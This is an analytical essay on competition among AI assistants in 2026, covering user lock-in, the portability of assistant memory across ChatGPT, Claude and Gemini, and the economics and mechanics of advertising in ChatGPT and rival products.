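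Providers behave as if their heaviest subscribers might leave. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI doubled the usage limits for its work and coding tools on some Pro plans. The next day Anthropic removed a five-hour limit for verified users of its Ultra plan but kept the weekly one, according to *曝OpenAI拿下超6.7亿年单* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. If this was a response to OpenAI, competition gave these subscribers more for their money. It is weaker evidence about people on free plans, who bring in no subscription revenue.

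The most visible numbers from the 2026 campaign to leave ChatGPT are hard to interpret as a measure of consumer lock-in. People can pledge to leave and then stay. Someone who deletes the app can still use the website, and someone who cancels a subscription may keep a free account. A rise in downloads of a rival could come from people who now use both. Researchers would have to follow the same users for several months to find out how many left.

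Even if many users left and stayed away, that would show only that people can leave when they feel strongly. The same people might keep using a service as the quality of its answers gradually declined, especially if they didn't notice the decline.

### Telling loyalty from lock-in

Customers may stay because they like the product. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied how long people on OpenRouter kept using a model. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, were still using it five months later. People who started later were much less likely to stay. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that the first model to solve a difficult problem keeps the people who needed that problem solved, which they call strong lock-in.

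Loyalty to quality explains the data at least as well as switching costs do. Later users of a model would also have had to change their software to leave, yet more of them left than earlier users, so switching costs alone don't explain the difference. The later users may have built less around the model or needed it less. Some groups of DeepSeek users also became more active again after an initial decline, which suggests that people were able to switch to other models and later came back.

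A better test would compare new and existing customers when a rival makes a better offer. If most new customers, who have nothing to move, choose the rival while similar existing customers stay, switching costs are probably the reason. If both groups choose the established provider, its quality is a more likely reason. The comparison is imperfect because existing customers have already chosen that provider once and may have unusual tastes or needs.

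An experiment could avoid this problem. A company could offer the same prices to all of a rival's customers, but offer free help with moving to a randomly chosen half. If more of the customers offered help switched, the difficulty of moving must have been keeping some of them from switching. OpenAI already gives some customers free credits, and at least one startup has OpenAI engineers in a shared chat channel to fix problems with Codex. But OpenAI chooses who gets this help, and free credits also lower the price, so these cases can't show the effect of making moving easier alone.

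Researchers studying consumers would also have to check whether people know that a better assistant exists. They could take questions that users have asked and show them unlabelled answers from their current assistant and a rival. A user who prefers the rival's answers but stays after learning where they came from may be locked in. A user who switches as soon as they find out was only missing information, and making it easier to switch would not have helped them.

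## Memory features and the tools for moving them

Someone who changes assistants can leave behind months of preferences, corrections and project notes. Whether that locks them in depends on what the old assistant stored, how much of it they can take with them, and how quickly the new one could learn the rest.

### What assistants store

Assistants hold four main kinds of information about a user:

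- **Saved facts** are short entries such as "prefers British spelling." The user can ask for one, or the assistant can add it unprompted.
- **Summaries of past chats** are descriptions of the user that the assistant infers from conversations and keeps revising.
- **Project files and instructions** are documents and standing directions that the user has supplied for a particular kind of work.
- **Raw history** is the full text of earlier conversations.

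ChatGPT can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may be incomplete. Some answers come with a list of the chats, files or emails they drew on, and that list may be incomplete too. So users can correct or delete much of what ChatGPT holds, but they can't know whether they have seen all of it.

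ChatGPT seems to save most memories without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 saved memories from regular ChatGPT users who had requested copies of their data under European data-protection law. Only 4% followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something. The researchers found these requests by searching for trigger words, so they may have missed some that were worded differently, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

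An AI model labelled 52% of the entries as containing psychological content, such as goals, beliefs or fears. The paper's example is a note that someone fears failure, particularly over career decisions. About 84% of the entries came directly from what the user had told ChatGPT. A new assistant would therefore have to learn a fairly accurate and sometimes intimate description of the user, most of which the user never set out to write.

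### What users can take with them

| Service | What users can see | What they can take out | What they can load in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved facts, a partial summary and some of the sources behind an answer | A file of past chats, and whatever ChatGPT lists when asked what it remembers | OpenAI's memory help page mentions no import tool |
| Claude | Its memory, in the form Claude itself uses | A file of past chats, and a copy of the memory text | A pasted list of memories, but not past chats |
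| Gemini | Past chats, including imported ones | Google's import instructions cover only moving in | A pasted list of memories, and files of past chats |

Anthropic released its import tool on 2 March 2026. The user pastes a prompt written by Anthropic into the old assistant, then pastes the reply into Claude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives the full prompt, with which the user requests every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible, and then asks whether anything is missing. The page also explains how to get Claude to write out its own memory for use elsewhere.

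Google followed on 26 March with a similar tool and a way to import whole conversations, both announced in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026). Users download a chat archive from ChatGPT or Claude and upload it to Gemini, where they can search and continue the old conversations. Google limits uploads to 5 GB per file and five files a day (*Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). In the spring, the tool worked only with personal accounts and was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Meta also accepts chat files from other services, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026).

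A full archive may let the new assistant reconstruct part of the old one's memory. Dash and colleagues trained openly available models to write memories from users' messages, and the results were about 60% similar in meaning to those ChatGPT had saved. A company with a stronger model could probably do better.

#### One user's move

Suppose Maya, a freelance translator, has used ChatGPT for two years and wants to try Claude. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* and Anthropic's page describe what she has to do:

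1. In Claude's settings she turns on memory, selects "Start import" and copies the prompt.
2. She checks that memory is on in ChatGPT, then pastes the prompt into a new chat. ChatGPT replies with a list of what it has stored.
3. She deletes a line about a medical test and pastes the rest into Claude.
4. Claude extracts what it considers important and saves it as separate entries, which she reviews.

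Her preferred spelling, regular clients and rules for translating contracts will probably transfer to Claude. The import may leave out her daughter's name and her own nut allergy, because Anthropic designed Claude's memory around work and warns that it may drop unrelated personal details. She can add anything missing by hand.

When a user moves from ChatGPT to Claude, her old conversations stay in ChatGPT. The custom GPT she set up for checking invoices, which is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, stays there too. Make Tech Easier advises people to rebuild custom GPTs in Claude by copying the instructions into a new project. She also has to upload her reference files again and reconnect her email.

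Maya can't easily tell whether ChatGPT's list was complete. She can ask, but the answer comes from the same assistant that may have left something out, and OpenAI's summary is incomplete. Anthropic describes imports as experimental and says Claude may not always incorporate the imported memories.

If she chose Gemini instead, she could also bring her conversations, although preparing the download can take up to a day. Google would save them to her account and could use them to train its models. She could not have used the tool in the spring if she lived in Lisbon.

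### Who gains from easier moves

Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells visitors that they have spent months teaching another AI how they work and shouldn't lose that by trying something new. Google gives much the same reason for its own tool, which it was still promoting in November in *ICYMI* (2026). Android Authority puts the commercial case more bluntly, saying that ChatGPT had the advantage of being first and that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their memory and history.

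Suppose a leading assistant has 80 users and a challenger has 20, and a tenth of each group would switch if moving were easier in both directions. Eight users would move to the challenger and two to the leader, so the challenger would gain six overall. The challenger would benefit even more from an import tool, which makes it easier to join the challenger but not to leave it. The leader could build one too, but it has fewer people to win. Easy exports might reassure cautious new customers that they won't be trapped, though this benefit is probably small for a service that most people already know.

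OpenAI's behaviour fits this account. Its help page on memory describes no way to import ordinary chats from a rival. But for Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI built an importer that goes further than Anthropic's or Google's. OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* says the importer can bring over instructions, settings, connections to other tools and recent sessions from another coding agent. The command-line version at first accepted only material from Anthropic's Claude Code. *The /import Expansion in v0.145* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended it on 21 July 2026 to the coding tool Cursor and to memories attached to particular projects.

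OpenAI was trying to win coding customers from Anthropic, but it had the most users to lose in consumer chat. Its finances were the same in both markets, so thin margins don't explain the difference. A technical explanation is that a coding agent keeps much of its setup in files on the user's computer, where Codex can read them directly. Classmethod's *I tried importing Claude Code's settings and chat history using /import* describes how Codex converts Claude Code's instruction file into its own format. ChatGPT has no such access to memories on Anthropic's or Google's servers, although a copied prompt would get around that, as it does for Claude and Gemini.

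### An economic model of memory

*Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) starts from the observation that a memory is free to copy but takes work to keep accurate, because people move, change jobs and change their minds. The user has to supply corrections and new information, and the platform has to build software that uses them well.

#### Why a platform might withhold portability

In Chen and colleagues' model, a single platform holds a person's memory and sells access to it. Making the memory portable brings the platform no extra revenue and gives the person a better alternative, so the platform may have to offer them more to stay. Chen and colleagues conclude that the platform will not offer portability voluntarily. It also prefers that some users remain unaware of what it extracts, because unaware users neither hide information nor ask for payment. These two choices keep control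 with the platform even if the law names the user as the owner.

The import tools only partly test the paper's claim, because Anthropic and Google made it easier to leave other companies' services, not their own. A leading platform may still have no wish to help its users leave, but the tools contradict the paper's broader statement that no private actor supplies portability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns a monopolist and that competition might change it. They doubt that it would, because every established platform benefits when memory is hard to move. But a small platform may gain more by making it easier to move memory from a large rival than it loses by making its own easier to copy.

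Anthropic's export instructions are harder to reconcile with the prediction, since they help Claude's own users leave. But they cost Anthropic very little, and a company that asks people to import their memories would look inconsistent if it stopped them from exporting those memories. Downloads of past chats are weaker evidence that companies choose to let users move their data, because European law gives people a right to copies of it.

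A market leader also can't withhold memory completely if its assistant will list what it remembers when a user asks. The company could train the assistant to refuse or to give shorter lists, but users would probably notice a refusal. Users can copy the text to another service, but not the old model's way of using it. Chen and colleagues define portability by whether exported memory works as well elsewhere, and by that standard today's tools make memory only partly portable.

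#### How wider use could shrink the stock

Chen and colleagues also find that spreading memory more widely can leave less of it in the long run. In each period a share δ of the stock goes out of date, and upkeep adds new material:

next stock = (1 − δ) × current stock + upkeep

In the simplest version, upkeep is k₁ × (user's stake) + k₂ × (platform's stake), where k₁ and k₂ measure how productive each side's effort is. Each side's stake is what it gains from an extra unit of accurate memory.

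Let n be the share of potential buyers who get access. The platform must lower its price to reach more of them, so its stake is n(1 − n). If the user receives no payment, their stake is u − λn, where u is their benefit from being remembered accurately and λ is the harm from each use by someone else. For example, an insurer that knows a person's worries could use them against that person.

The following figures use invented values of 0.5 for u, 0.4 for λ, 1 for both k₁ and k₂, and 0.2 for δ.

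| Buyers with access | User's stake | Platform's stake | Upkeep per period | Long-run stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 2.75 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 2.75 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 1.70 |

Up to 30%, the platform's growing stake more than offsets the user's growing reluctance. Between 30% and 50%, the platform's stake still grows, but not enough to offset the user's reluctance. Above 50%, the platform has to cut its price so far that its stake falls too.

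Chen and colleagues count portability among the policies that widen access, but this describes Maya's move poorly. She gives her memory to an assistant of her choice, for her own benefit, and nobody buys a licence to use it against her. If λ is zero, wider access never reduces her stake. The result applies better to a market where companies trade people's memories, or to an assistant that passes them to advertisers.

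Chen and colleagues say that their argument would also fail if users contributed almost nothing to keeping memories valid. The finding that ChatGPT created 96% of memories without a request is some evidence that users make little deliberate effort, since they seem to supply most of the material just by using the assistant. But they might talk less freely if they knew that others would see the resulting memories, and corrections could be valuable even if they are rare.

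The supporting evidence comes from a simulated economy with no real users. Across 36 settings, the model correctly predicted whether wider access would raise or lower the stock at 86% of the points where it predicted a noticeable change. In the worst setting, it was right 51% of the time.

### The psychological cost of leaving

Leaving an assistant could be hard even for someone who loses no useful information. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* compares accumulated context to the friends who kept people on social media, and describes an assistant that knows its user's work, fears and habits of mind. On this view, starting again with an assistant that doesn't know the user is unpleasant as well as time-consuming.

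*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) offers a more developed theory. People normally forget much of what passes between them, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. An assistant can keep everything, so the company behind it can draw selectively on a shared past that the user only partly remembers. Dorri and Zwick argue that this makes users dependent, especially when the relationship is long or the subject is serious, such as health or money. They expect the effect to be weaker when users can see and delete what the assistant keeps.

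Dorri and Zwick offer these as propositions for others to test and report no measurements. The figures from Dash and colleagues describe what ChatGPT stores, not how its users would feel about losing it, so they don't provide the missing measurements either.

Researchers could measure the cost of switching by asking people how much they would have to be paid to use a different, equally good assistant for a month. Half of them, chosen at random, would get a new assistant with an exact copy of the old one's memory, and the other half would start with nothing. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the stored information is worth to them. If people with a full copy still asked for much more than the trouble of moving could justify, habit or attachment would be a likely reason.

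### Usefulness and better models

Some users stay because memory makes an assistant more useful. In Sanglaji's example, Gemini can build a Barcelona itinerary around the neighbourhood the user chose in an earlier chat.

Even so, a rival's model may be so much better that users who switch hardly miss the memory they leave behind. The Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes moving data between services, argued in *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) that differences between models and their training probably shape a user's experience far more than personal customization does. Assistants have since begun to draw on whole chat histories and connected email, so customization may matter more now.

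For routine work, starting again with a new assistant could still take little time. Suppose the new assistant wastes three minutes a day for a month while it learns someone's preferences, or 90 minutes in all. If its better answers save five minutes a day, they make up for that in 18 days; if they save only one minute a day, it takes three months. An import that carried over two thirds of the useful memory would reduce the loss to 30 minutes. This is less reassuring for someone who has used an assistant throughout a long illness or a complicated legal dispute, where one forgotten detail could matter more than many saved minutes.

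Old memories also lose value as people change. In one setting of the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the personal part of a memory keeps 72% of its value after one period (of arbitrary length) without upkeep and 20% after five. To catch up, a new assistant needs to learn only what is still true about the user.

### Memory that users hold themselves

Users could instead keep the memory themselves and share it with whichever assistant they are using. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* proposes a store of personal context that the user controls and shares in part, depending on who is asking and why. Maya could give Claude her translation rules and tell a restaurant-booking agent about her allergy, and neither company would hold the only copy.

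Some tools for moving chat history between AI services already exist. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes an open-source tool that runs on the user's computer and turns downloaded ChatGPT conversations into context for other agents. According to its page *AI & Data Portability*, the organization has also written a common format for exported chats so that services would not each need a separate converter.

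User ownership creates an incentive problem in Chen and colleagues' model, where the platform stops maintaining a memory if the user receives all the income from it. This result depends partly on their assumption, in this comparison, that the platform earns money from accurate memory only by selling access to it. But a provider that sells subscriptions has a reason to remember its users well, whoever owns the record.

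Security is a more serious problem. A full archive of someone's conversations is dangerous if the wrong person gets it, and *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* gives the example of an activist stopped at a checkpoint with one on their phone. A data store that answers requests from agents also has to verify who is asking, since an impostor could collect everything at once. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) calls for services to vet each other's security before they exchange data directly. However, every check slows the move and could give an incumbent an excuse for delay.

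The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a tool called Selective Memory that lets people share less. It reads a ChatGPT or Claude archive on the user's own device and uses keywords and simple patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive. The user decides what to keep, black out or leave out. For now, users have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time, which few casual users will do.

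Users who store the original memories themselves still do not control copies. Once an assistant has read a memory, the provider can store the information under its own terms, and withdrawing access later may not erase it.

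## Advertising in deployed assistants

Since February 2026, OpenAI has also used what ChatGPT remembers about people to choose which advertisements to show them. OpenAI's example alone isn't enough to tell whether thin margins led to this, because its heavy spending and its huge number of non-paying users could each explain it. Other providers have different finances and customers, so comparing providers gives a rough test.

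### How ChatGPT came to carry ads

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising in AI chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort for the business, according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). By late 2025 the company was developing ads anyway. On 2 December Altman declared an internal "code red" to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and the advertising work paused, the trade publication PPC Land reports. About six weeks later, on 16 January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that ad tests would soon begin.

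The first ads in ChatGPT appeared on 9 February, for logged-in American adults on the free version or the $8 Go plan. Advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000. By late March, more than 600 advertisers were taking part, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*.

OpenAI then opened the system to smaller businesses. In May it launched a self-service site where a company can set a budget, upload an ad and pay only when someone clicks, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is running a mature advertising operation just 6 months after launch* reported that OpenAI dropped the minimum spend that month and in June let advertisers upload lists of their own customers for targeting. By then, ads in the United States could reach people who had not logged in, according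 to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

On 31 August OpenAI announced that its advertising had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion. By October the company had more than 100,000 advertisers and sold ads in 89 countries.

OpenAI has also introduced new ad formats. In September it announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad chat with an agent that the advertiser sponsors (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it added picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026)).

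In November The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had turned to two companies whose software places ads across many websites. If ChatGPT has unused ad space, a shortage of suitable advertisers partly limits how many ads it shows, and that number may rise as more of them join.

### What a $1 billion run rate means

In April, OpenAI expected to make $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* presented the August figure as bringing that target closer, but a run rate only projects the current pace over a full year. If the pace rose smoothly from $100 million a year in late March to $1 billion a year at the end of August, ads had earned only about $175 million by then. Reaching the target would require another $2.3 billion in four months, an average pace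 of about $7 billion a year.

OpenAI said its ad revenue grew by more than 25% in the first weeks of August (EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*). If growth continued at 25% a month, annualized ad revenue would reach about $2.4 billion by the end of December, but total ad revenue for the year would be only about $0.7 billion. The target therefore looks realistic as an annualized rate at year-end, but far out of reach as total revenue for 2026.

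At the end of August ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so ads were bringing in about a dollar per user per year. This average includes subscribers who see no ads and people in countries where ad sales had barely started, so established markets must bring in more per user. A dollar is still very little. OpenAI recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click, and at $4 a click, a dollar a year amounts to one click per user every four years.

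Ads are also a small part of OpenAI's revenue. Sacra estimates the company's total run rate at $40 billion in July, which would make the August ad business at most about 2.5% of revenue.

It isn't clear how well the ads work for the businesses that buy them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) mentions an online retailer whose sales were three times what it spent on ads. A few days earlier, advertising agencies had complained online that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). One retailer and the agencies that chose to post complaints may not be representative.

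### Ads as a way to pay for free access

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it gives people better access to AI without requiring them to pay. The Go plan costs $96 a year, which is a lot for many students and for most people in poor countries. Suppose someone values the free version at $50 a year without ads and would pay $3 a year to avoid them. With ads, they are still $47 better off than without ChatGPT.

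Many people seem willing to put up with ads in return for free access. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that most members of its consumer panel would do so, though they disliked ads that blur into information. OpenAI lets free users turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages. The share who make that choice would be better evidence than a survey, provided users know about the option.

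However, subscribers and investors paid for a free version of ChatGPT without ads for more than three years. The estimates by Sevilla and colleagues imply that serving free users cost roughly $4 billion to $6 billion a year in late 2025. At the August pace, ad revenue would cover between a sixth and a quarter of that. Ads help pay for free access and may allow more generous usage limits, but most of the money still comes from elsewhere. If ad revenue grows several times over, the case for ads as a way to fund free access will become stronger, and OpenAI will also have more to lose from any limit on ads.

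Some users with free access may see more ads than others. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa audited ChatGPT with 91 simulated accounts, designed to represent users with different incomes and racial backgrounds. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they collected 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations, or about one in every 35. For each extra $1,000 of household income, the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2%, which compounds to about 45% over a $30,000 difference.

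It is unclear from the audit whether advertisers sought out poorer users or the simulated accounts had different conversations. If the pattern holds for real users, the people least able to afford an ad-free plan see the most ads.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes the main steps. Suppose someone on the free plan asks for help with a potluck dinner.

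1. ChatGPT works on its answer while separate programs look for an ad. If the ad is late, the answer appears without it.
2. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It uses them to find ads that might fit, such as one for a meal kit.
3. A language model trained for this task interprets the conversation and nominates candidates. Advertisers can supply "context hints" describing suitable conversations, but they can't buy an exact keyword.
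4. If the user has left personalization on, the system can also use past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads. Someone who once mentioned being vegetarian might see a vegetarian meal kit.
5. Filters remove ads that break OpenAI's rules, miss the advertiser's chosen audience or exceed its budget.
6. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
7. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer with a label.
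8. If the user clicks and then buys something, code on the advertiser's website or a message from its server can report the purchase to OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls the sixth step a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual version, the platform multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $4 per click with a relevance of 0.9, and a credit card company bids $8 with a relevance of 0.3. Their scores are 3.6 and 2.4, so the meal-kit company wins despite bidding half as much. It pays about $2.67 per click, since a bid of that size times its relevance of 0.9 matches the credit card company's score of 2.4.

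This weighting favours ads that suit the conversation, but a relevant product can still be a bad buy. Two lenders may be equally relevant to someone asking about car loans. The one that charges more interest earns more from each borrower, so it can afford to bid more for the ad.

Tracking purchases may strengthen this effect. By August, advertisers in most campaigns either paid per click or had OpenAI's system aim for an outcome such as a sale. Sales data improve the system's predictions of which ads lead people to buy, and advertisers will pay more for ad space that produces sales. The data don't include whether the buyer needed the product or could have found it for less.

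Ads in ChatGPT appear most often when people are close to buying. Evertune, a company that sells tools to ChatGPT advertisers, found ads in about 13% of responses in June (Robinson 2026, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*). In a later test, it found ads in 72% of replies to prompts that included phrases such as "where to buy" or "best deals," but in only about 13% of replies to questions about product quality, such as which car is most comfortable (Evertune, *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*). Evertune chose commercial topics such as finance and travel, so ordinary users probably see ads less often than these figures suggest.

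### Which of OpenAI's limits outsiders can check

OpenAI has published several limits on its advertising. Outsiders can easily test some of them, but checking the others requires records that only the company has.

| OpenAI's commitment | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Ads carry a label and stay separate from the answer | Yes, by looking at the screen |
| Ads don't influence answers | Partly, by comparing answers from accounts with and without ads |
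| Advertisers can't see conversations | Partly, because advertisers know what data they receive |
| No ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics | Yes, by asking about those topics |
| No ads on accounts that belong to people under 18 | Partly, but only OpenAI can measure how often it misjudges age |
| OpenAI doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT | No, this requires internal records |
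| At least one paid plan stays free of ads | Yes |

The audit by Lurie and colleagues supports the first commitment, since the ads it collected were clearly separate from ChatGPT's text. The second is harder to verify. A tester could ask the same questions from accounts with ads on and off, and count how often the answers name an advertiser. This would catch direct influence, but if OpenAI had trained the model in a way that favoured commercial conversations, the answers would still match because both accounts use the same model.

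In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company's own measurements showed no effect on consumer trust and that users dismissed few ads, but it gave no figures.

Advertisers can't see the queries that OpenAI's system writes to match their ads, and OpenAI has no plans to reveal them, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. This follows from the privacy commitment and protects users, but it also means that an advertiser can't report that its ad appeared in a conversation where it didn't belong.

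A click can still reveal something about the conversation. Advertisers may add tracking codes to their links, so a shop could use one link for ads aimed at conversations about a first baby and another for conversations about retirement. When someone arrives through the first link, the shop can guess that they were discussing a first baby, but it can't be sure, because OpenAI treats advertisers' targeting hints only as guidance.

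OpenAI's limit on ads near sensitive topics already looks narrower than its announcement suggested. In January the company said that during the test it would not show ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics." Evertune asked about pharmaceutical topics in July and August and still received ads, though fewer than half as many as on other topics. One advertiser promoted comparisons of weight-loss drugs. OpenAI's detailed policy bans certain medical claims and unapproved products, so these ads may well have complied, but people who read only the January announcement would not expect them.

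OpenAI relies on its own models to recognize sensitive conversations. According to Stellar Moments' summary of a company podcast, an OpenAI representative named Awan said these models were more precise than any such system he had worked with. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, doubts that a model can reliably distinguish sensitive conversations from others across billions of personal questions. Outsiders could settle part of the disagreement by sending many test questions and publishing the error rate.

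OpenAI's commitment to an ad-free plan is easy to check but fairly weak. The company promised "a paid tier that's ad-free," so it could put ads in the $20 Plus plan and still keep its word as long as the $200 Pro plan had none. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that the company left this possibility open.

### Commissions on purchases

A company can also earn a commission on what people buy through its assistant. This creates a different conflict of interest from a labelled ad, because the product that earns the commission can be part of the answer itself.

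Suppose an assistant's provider earns 5% of each sale, and a user asks for a kettle. A $40 kettle would do the job and earn the provider $2, while a $120 model would earn $6. The provider earns nothing if the assistant points out that the user's old kettle only needs descaling. Shops that pay no commission are at a disadvantage, even if they have the best price. A flat fee per purchase would remove the reason to favour the expensive kettle, but the provider would still have a reason to encourage a purchase and to favour shops that pay.

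OpenAI tried commissions before it tried ads. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and charged sellers a fee. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI said this was more convenient for users, which is plausible, but it also favored shops that paid OpenAI a fee.

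Top Growth Marketing's *How ChatGPT Ads Work* reports that OpenAI shut the feature down and turned to paid listings, which match products from a retailer's catalogue to what the user describes. OpenAI is then paid for the advertisement rather than the sale, and a label on the advertisement can disclose that payment. The label will protect users much less if an assistant shops without the user watching each step.

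### What other providers do

Microsoft was probably the first large provider to put ads in an AI chatbot. Chris Ungureanu dates the ads to Bing Chat's launch in February 2023. According to Lapis' *What Is LLM Ad Infrastructure?*, Bing Chat's successor, Copilot, automatically draws ads from eligible campaigns that businesses already run with Microsoft.

Google shows ads with AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and extended these ads to eleven more countries by December 2025 (*Just Ask for a Table* (2026)). It also places labelled ads in AI Mode, a conversational form of search. But its Gemini app had no ads as of spring 2026. Goldman reports that two days before OpenAI's January announcement, Google denied having current plans to add them.

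In October 2025, Meta announced that what people say to its AI assistant would help to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, starting that December. A conversation that contains no ads may therefore still affect which ads the user sees later, and an audit of the chat window alone would miss this effect.

Amazon has shown sponsored products alongside its shopping assistant, Rufus. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that he saw opportunities for advertising in the voice assistant Alexa+. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, xAI's assistant. This would put paid content closer to the assistant's answers than OpenAI's stated rules allow.

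Perplexity, a start-up that runs an AI search engine, began testing ads in 2024 and had phased them out by February 2026.

Anthropic promised on 4 February 2026, five days before ads appeared in ChatGPT, that Claude would remain ad-free. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists three parts of the pledge: no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on Claude's answers, and no product placements the user didn't ask for. These terms do not rule out a commission on a purchase the user requests, as long as the commission doesn't affect the recommendation.

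Anthropic also mocked ads in AI assistants in a Super Bowl commercial. The company clearly hoped to win customers by leaving ads out, as one would expect if competition protects users. A public promise is harder to abandon quietly, although Anthropic could still change its mind.

### Whether profitable companies hold back

If thin margins drive advertising, very profitable companies should be slower to adopt it. The table sets each company's finances against what it did.

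| Product | Company's finances | Advertising | Existing ad business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Very profitable | Since 2023, as Bing Chat | Yes |
| Google's AI search | Very profitable | Since 2024 | Yes |
| Google's Gemini app | Very profitable | None as of spring 2026 | Yes |
| Meta's assistant | Very profitable | Conversations inform ads elsewhere, since December 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon's Rufus | Very profitable | Since 2024 | Yes |
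| Perplexity | Start-up funded by investors | Tested from 2024, then dropped | No |
| xAI's Grok | Making losses in 2025 | Announced in 2025 | Yes, through the social network X |
| ChatGPT | Heavy spending, little left after costs | Since February 2026 | No |
| Claude | Close to break-even in 2026 | None | No |

Thin margins alone don't predict which companies put ads in their AI products. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did so before OpenAI, while Perplexity dropped its ads and Anthropic refused to run any.

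Microsoft's and Google's existing ad businesses explain their early adoption of ads in assistants better than thin margins do. Both companies already had advertisers, sales staff and auction software, so adding a new place for ads cost them little. OpenAI had to build all of this, and it recruited a former Meta advertising executive to lead its ad sales. Google also had revenue to protect, because an AI summary without ads could replace a page of search results that carried them.

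Company-wide profits may also be the wrong measure. Copilot could lose money while the rest of Microsoft prospers, and Copilot's managers might then be under the same pressure as OpenAI's. This version of the claim is hard to test without separate accounts for each assistant.

The comparison supports the claim better if it covers only ChatGPT and the Gemini app. Both have large numbers of free users, but Google can fund Gemini from its other businesses, and OpenAI has no comparable source of money. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, drew this contrast when he commented on OpenAI's decision: "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue" (Fastline Marketing Group's *What the platform launched, what observers found*). As a rival, he has an interest in describing it that way, but the remark makes economic sense. A company with plenty of money can keep an assistant free of ads while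 it wins users, and introduce ads later. Google's restraint may therefore be an investment, and it doesn't show that a profitable provider will leave ads out for good.

Another possible explanation for Claude's lack of ads is that Anthropic has little to gain from them. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. Even if it had 100 million free users and earned a dollar a year from ads for each, as OpenAI does, the total would be $100 million, which Anthropic earned about every 13 hours in the third quarter. Its pledge not to run ads costs it very little for now and may reassure business customers.

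Businesses supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Sacra, yet the company has introduced ads. OpenAI stands out for the number of people who use ChatGPT while paying little or nothing. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites 800 million weekly users and a reported 35 million Plus or Pro subscribers, so about 4% of users had one of those ad-free plans. According to Fastline Marketing Group, Altman likewise explained the ads by saying that many people want to use AI heavily without paying for it.

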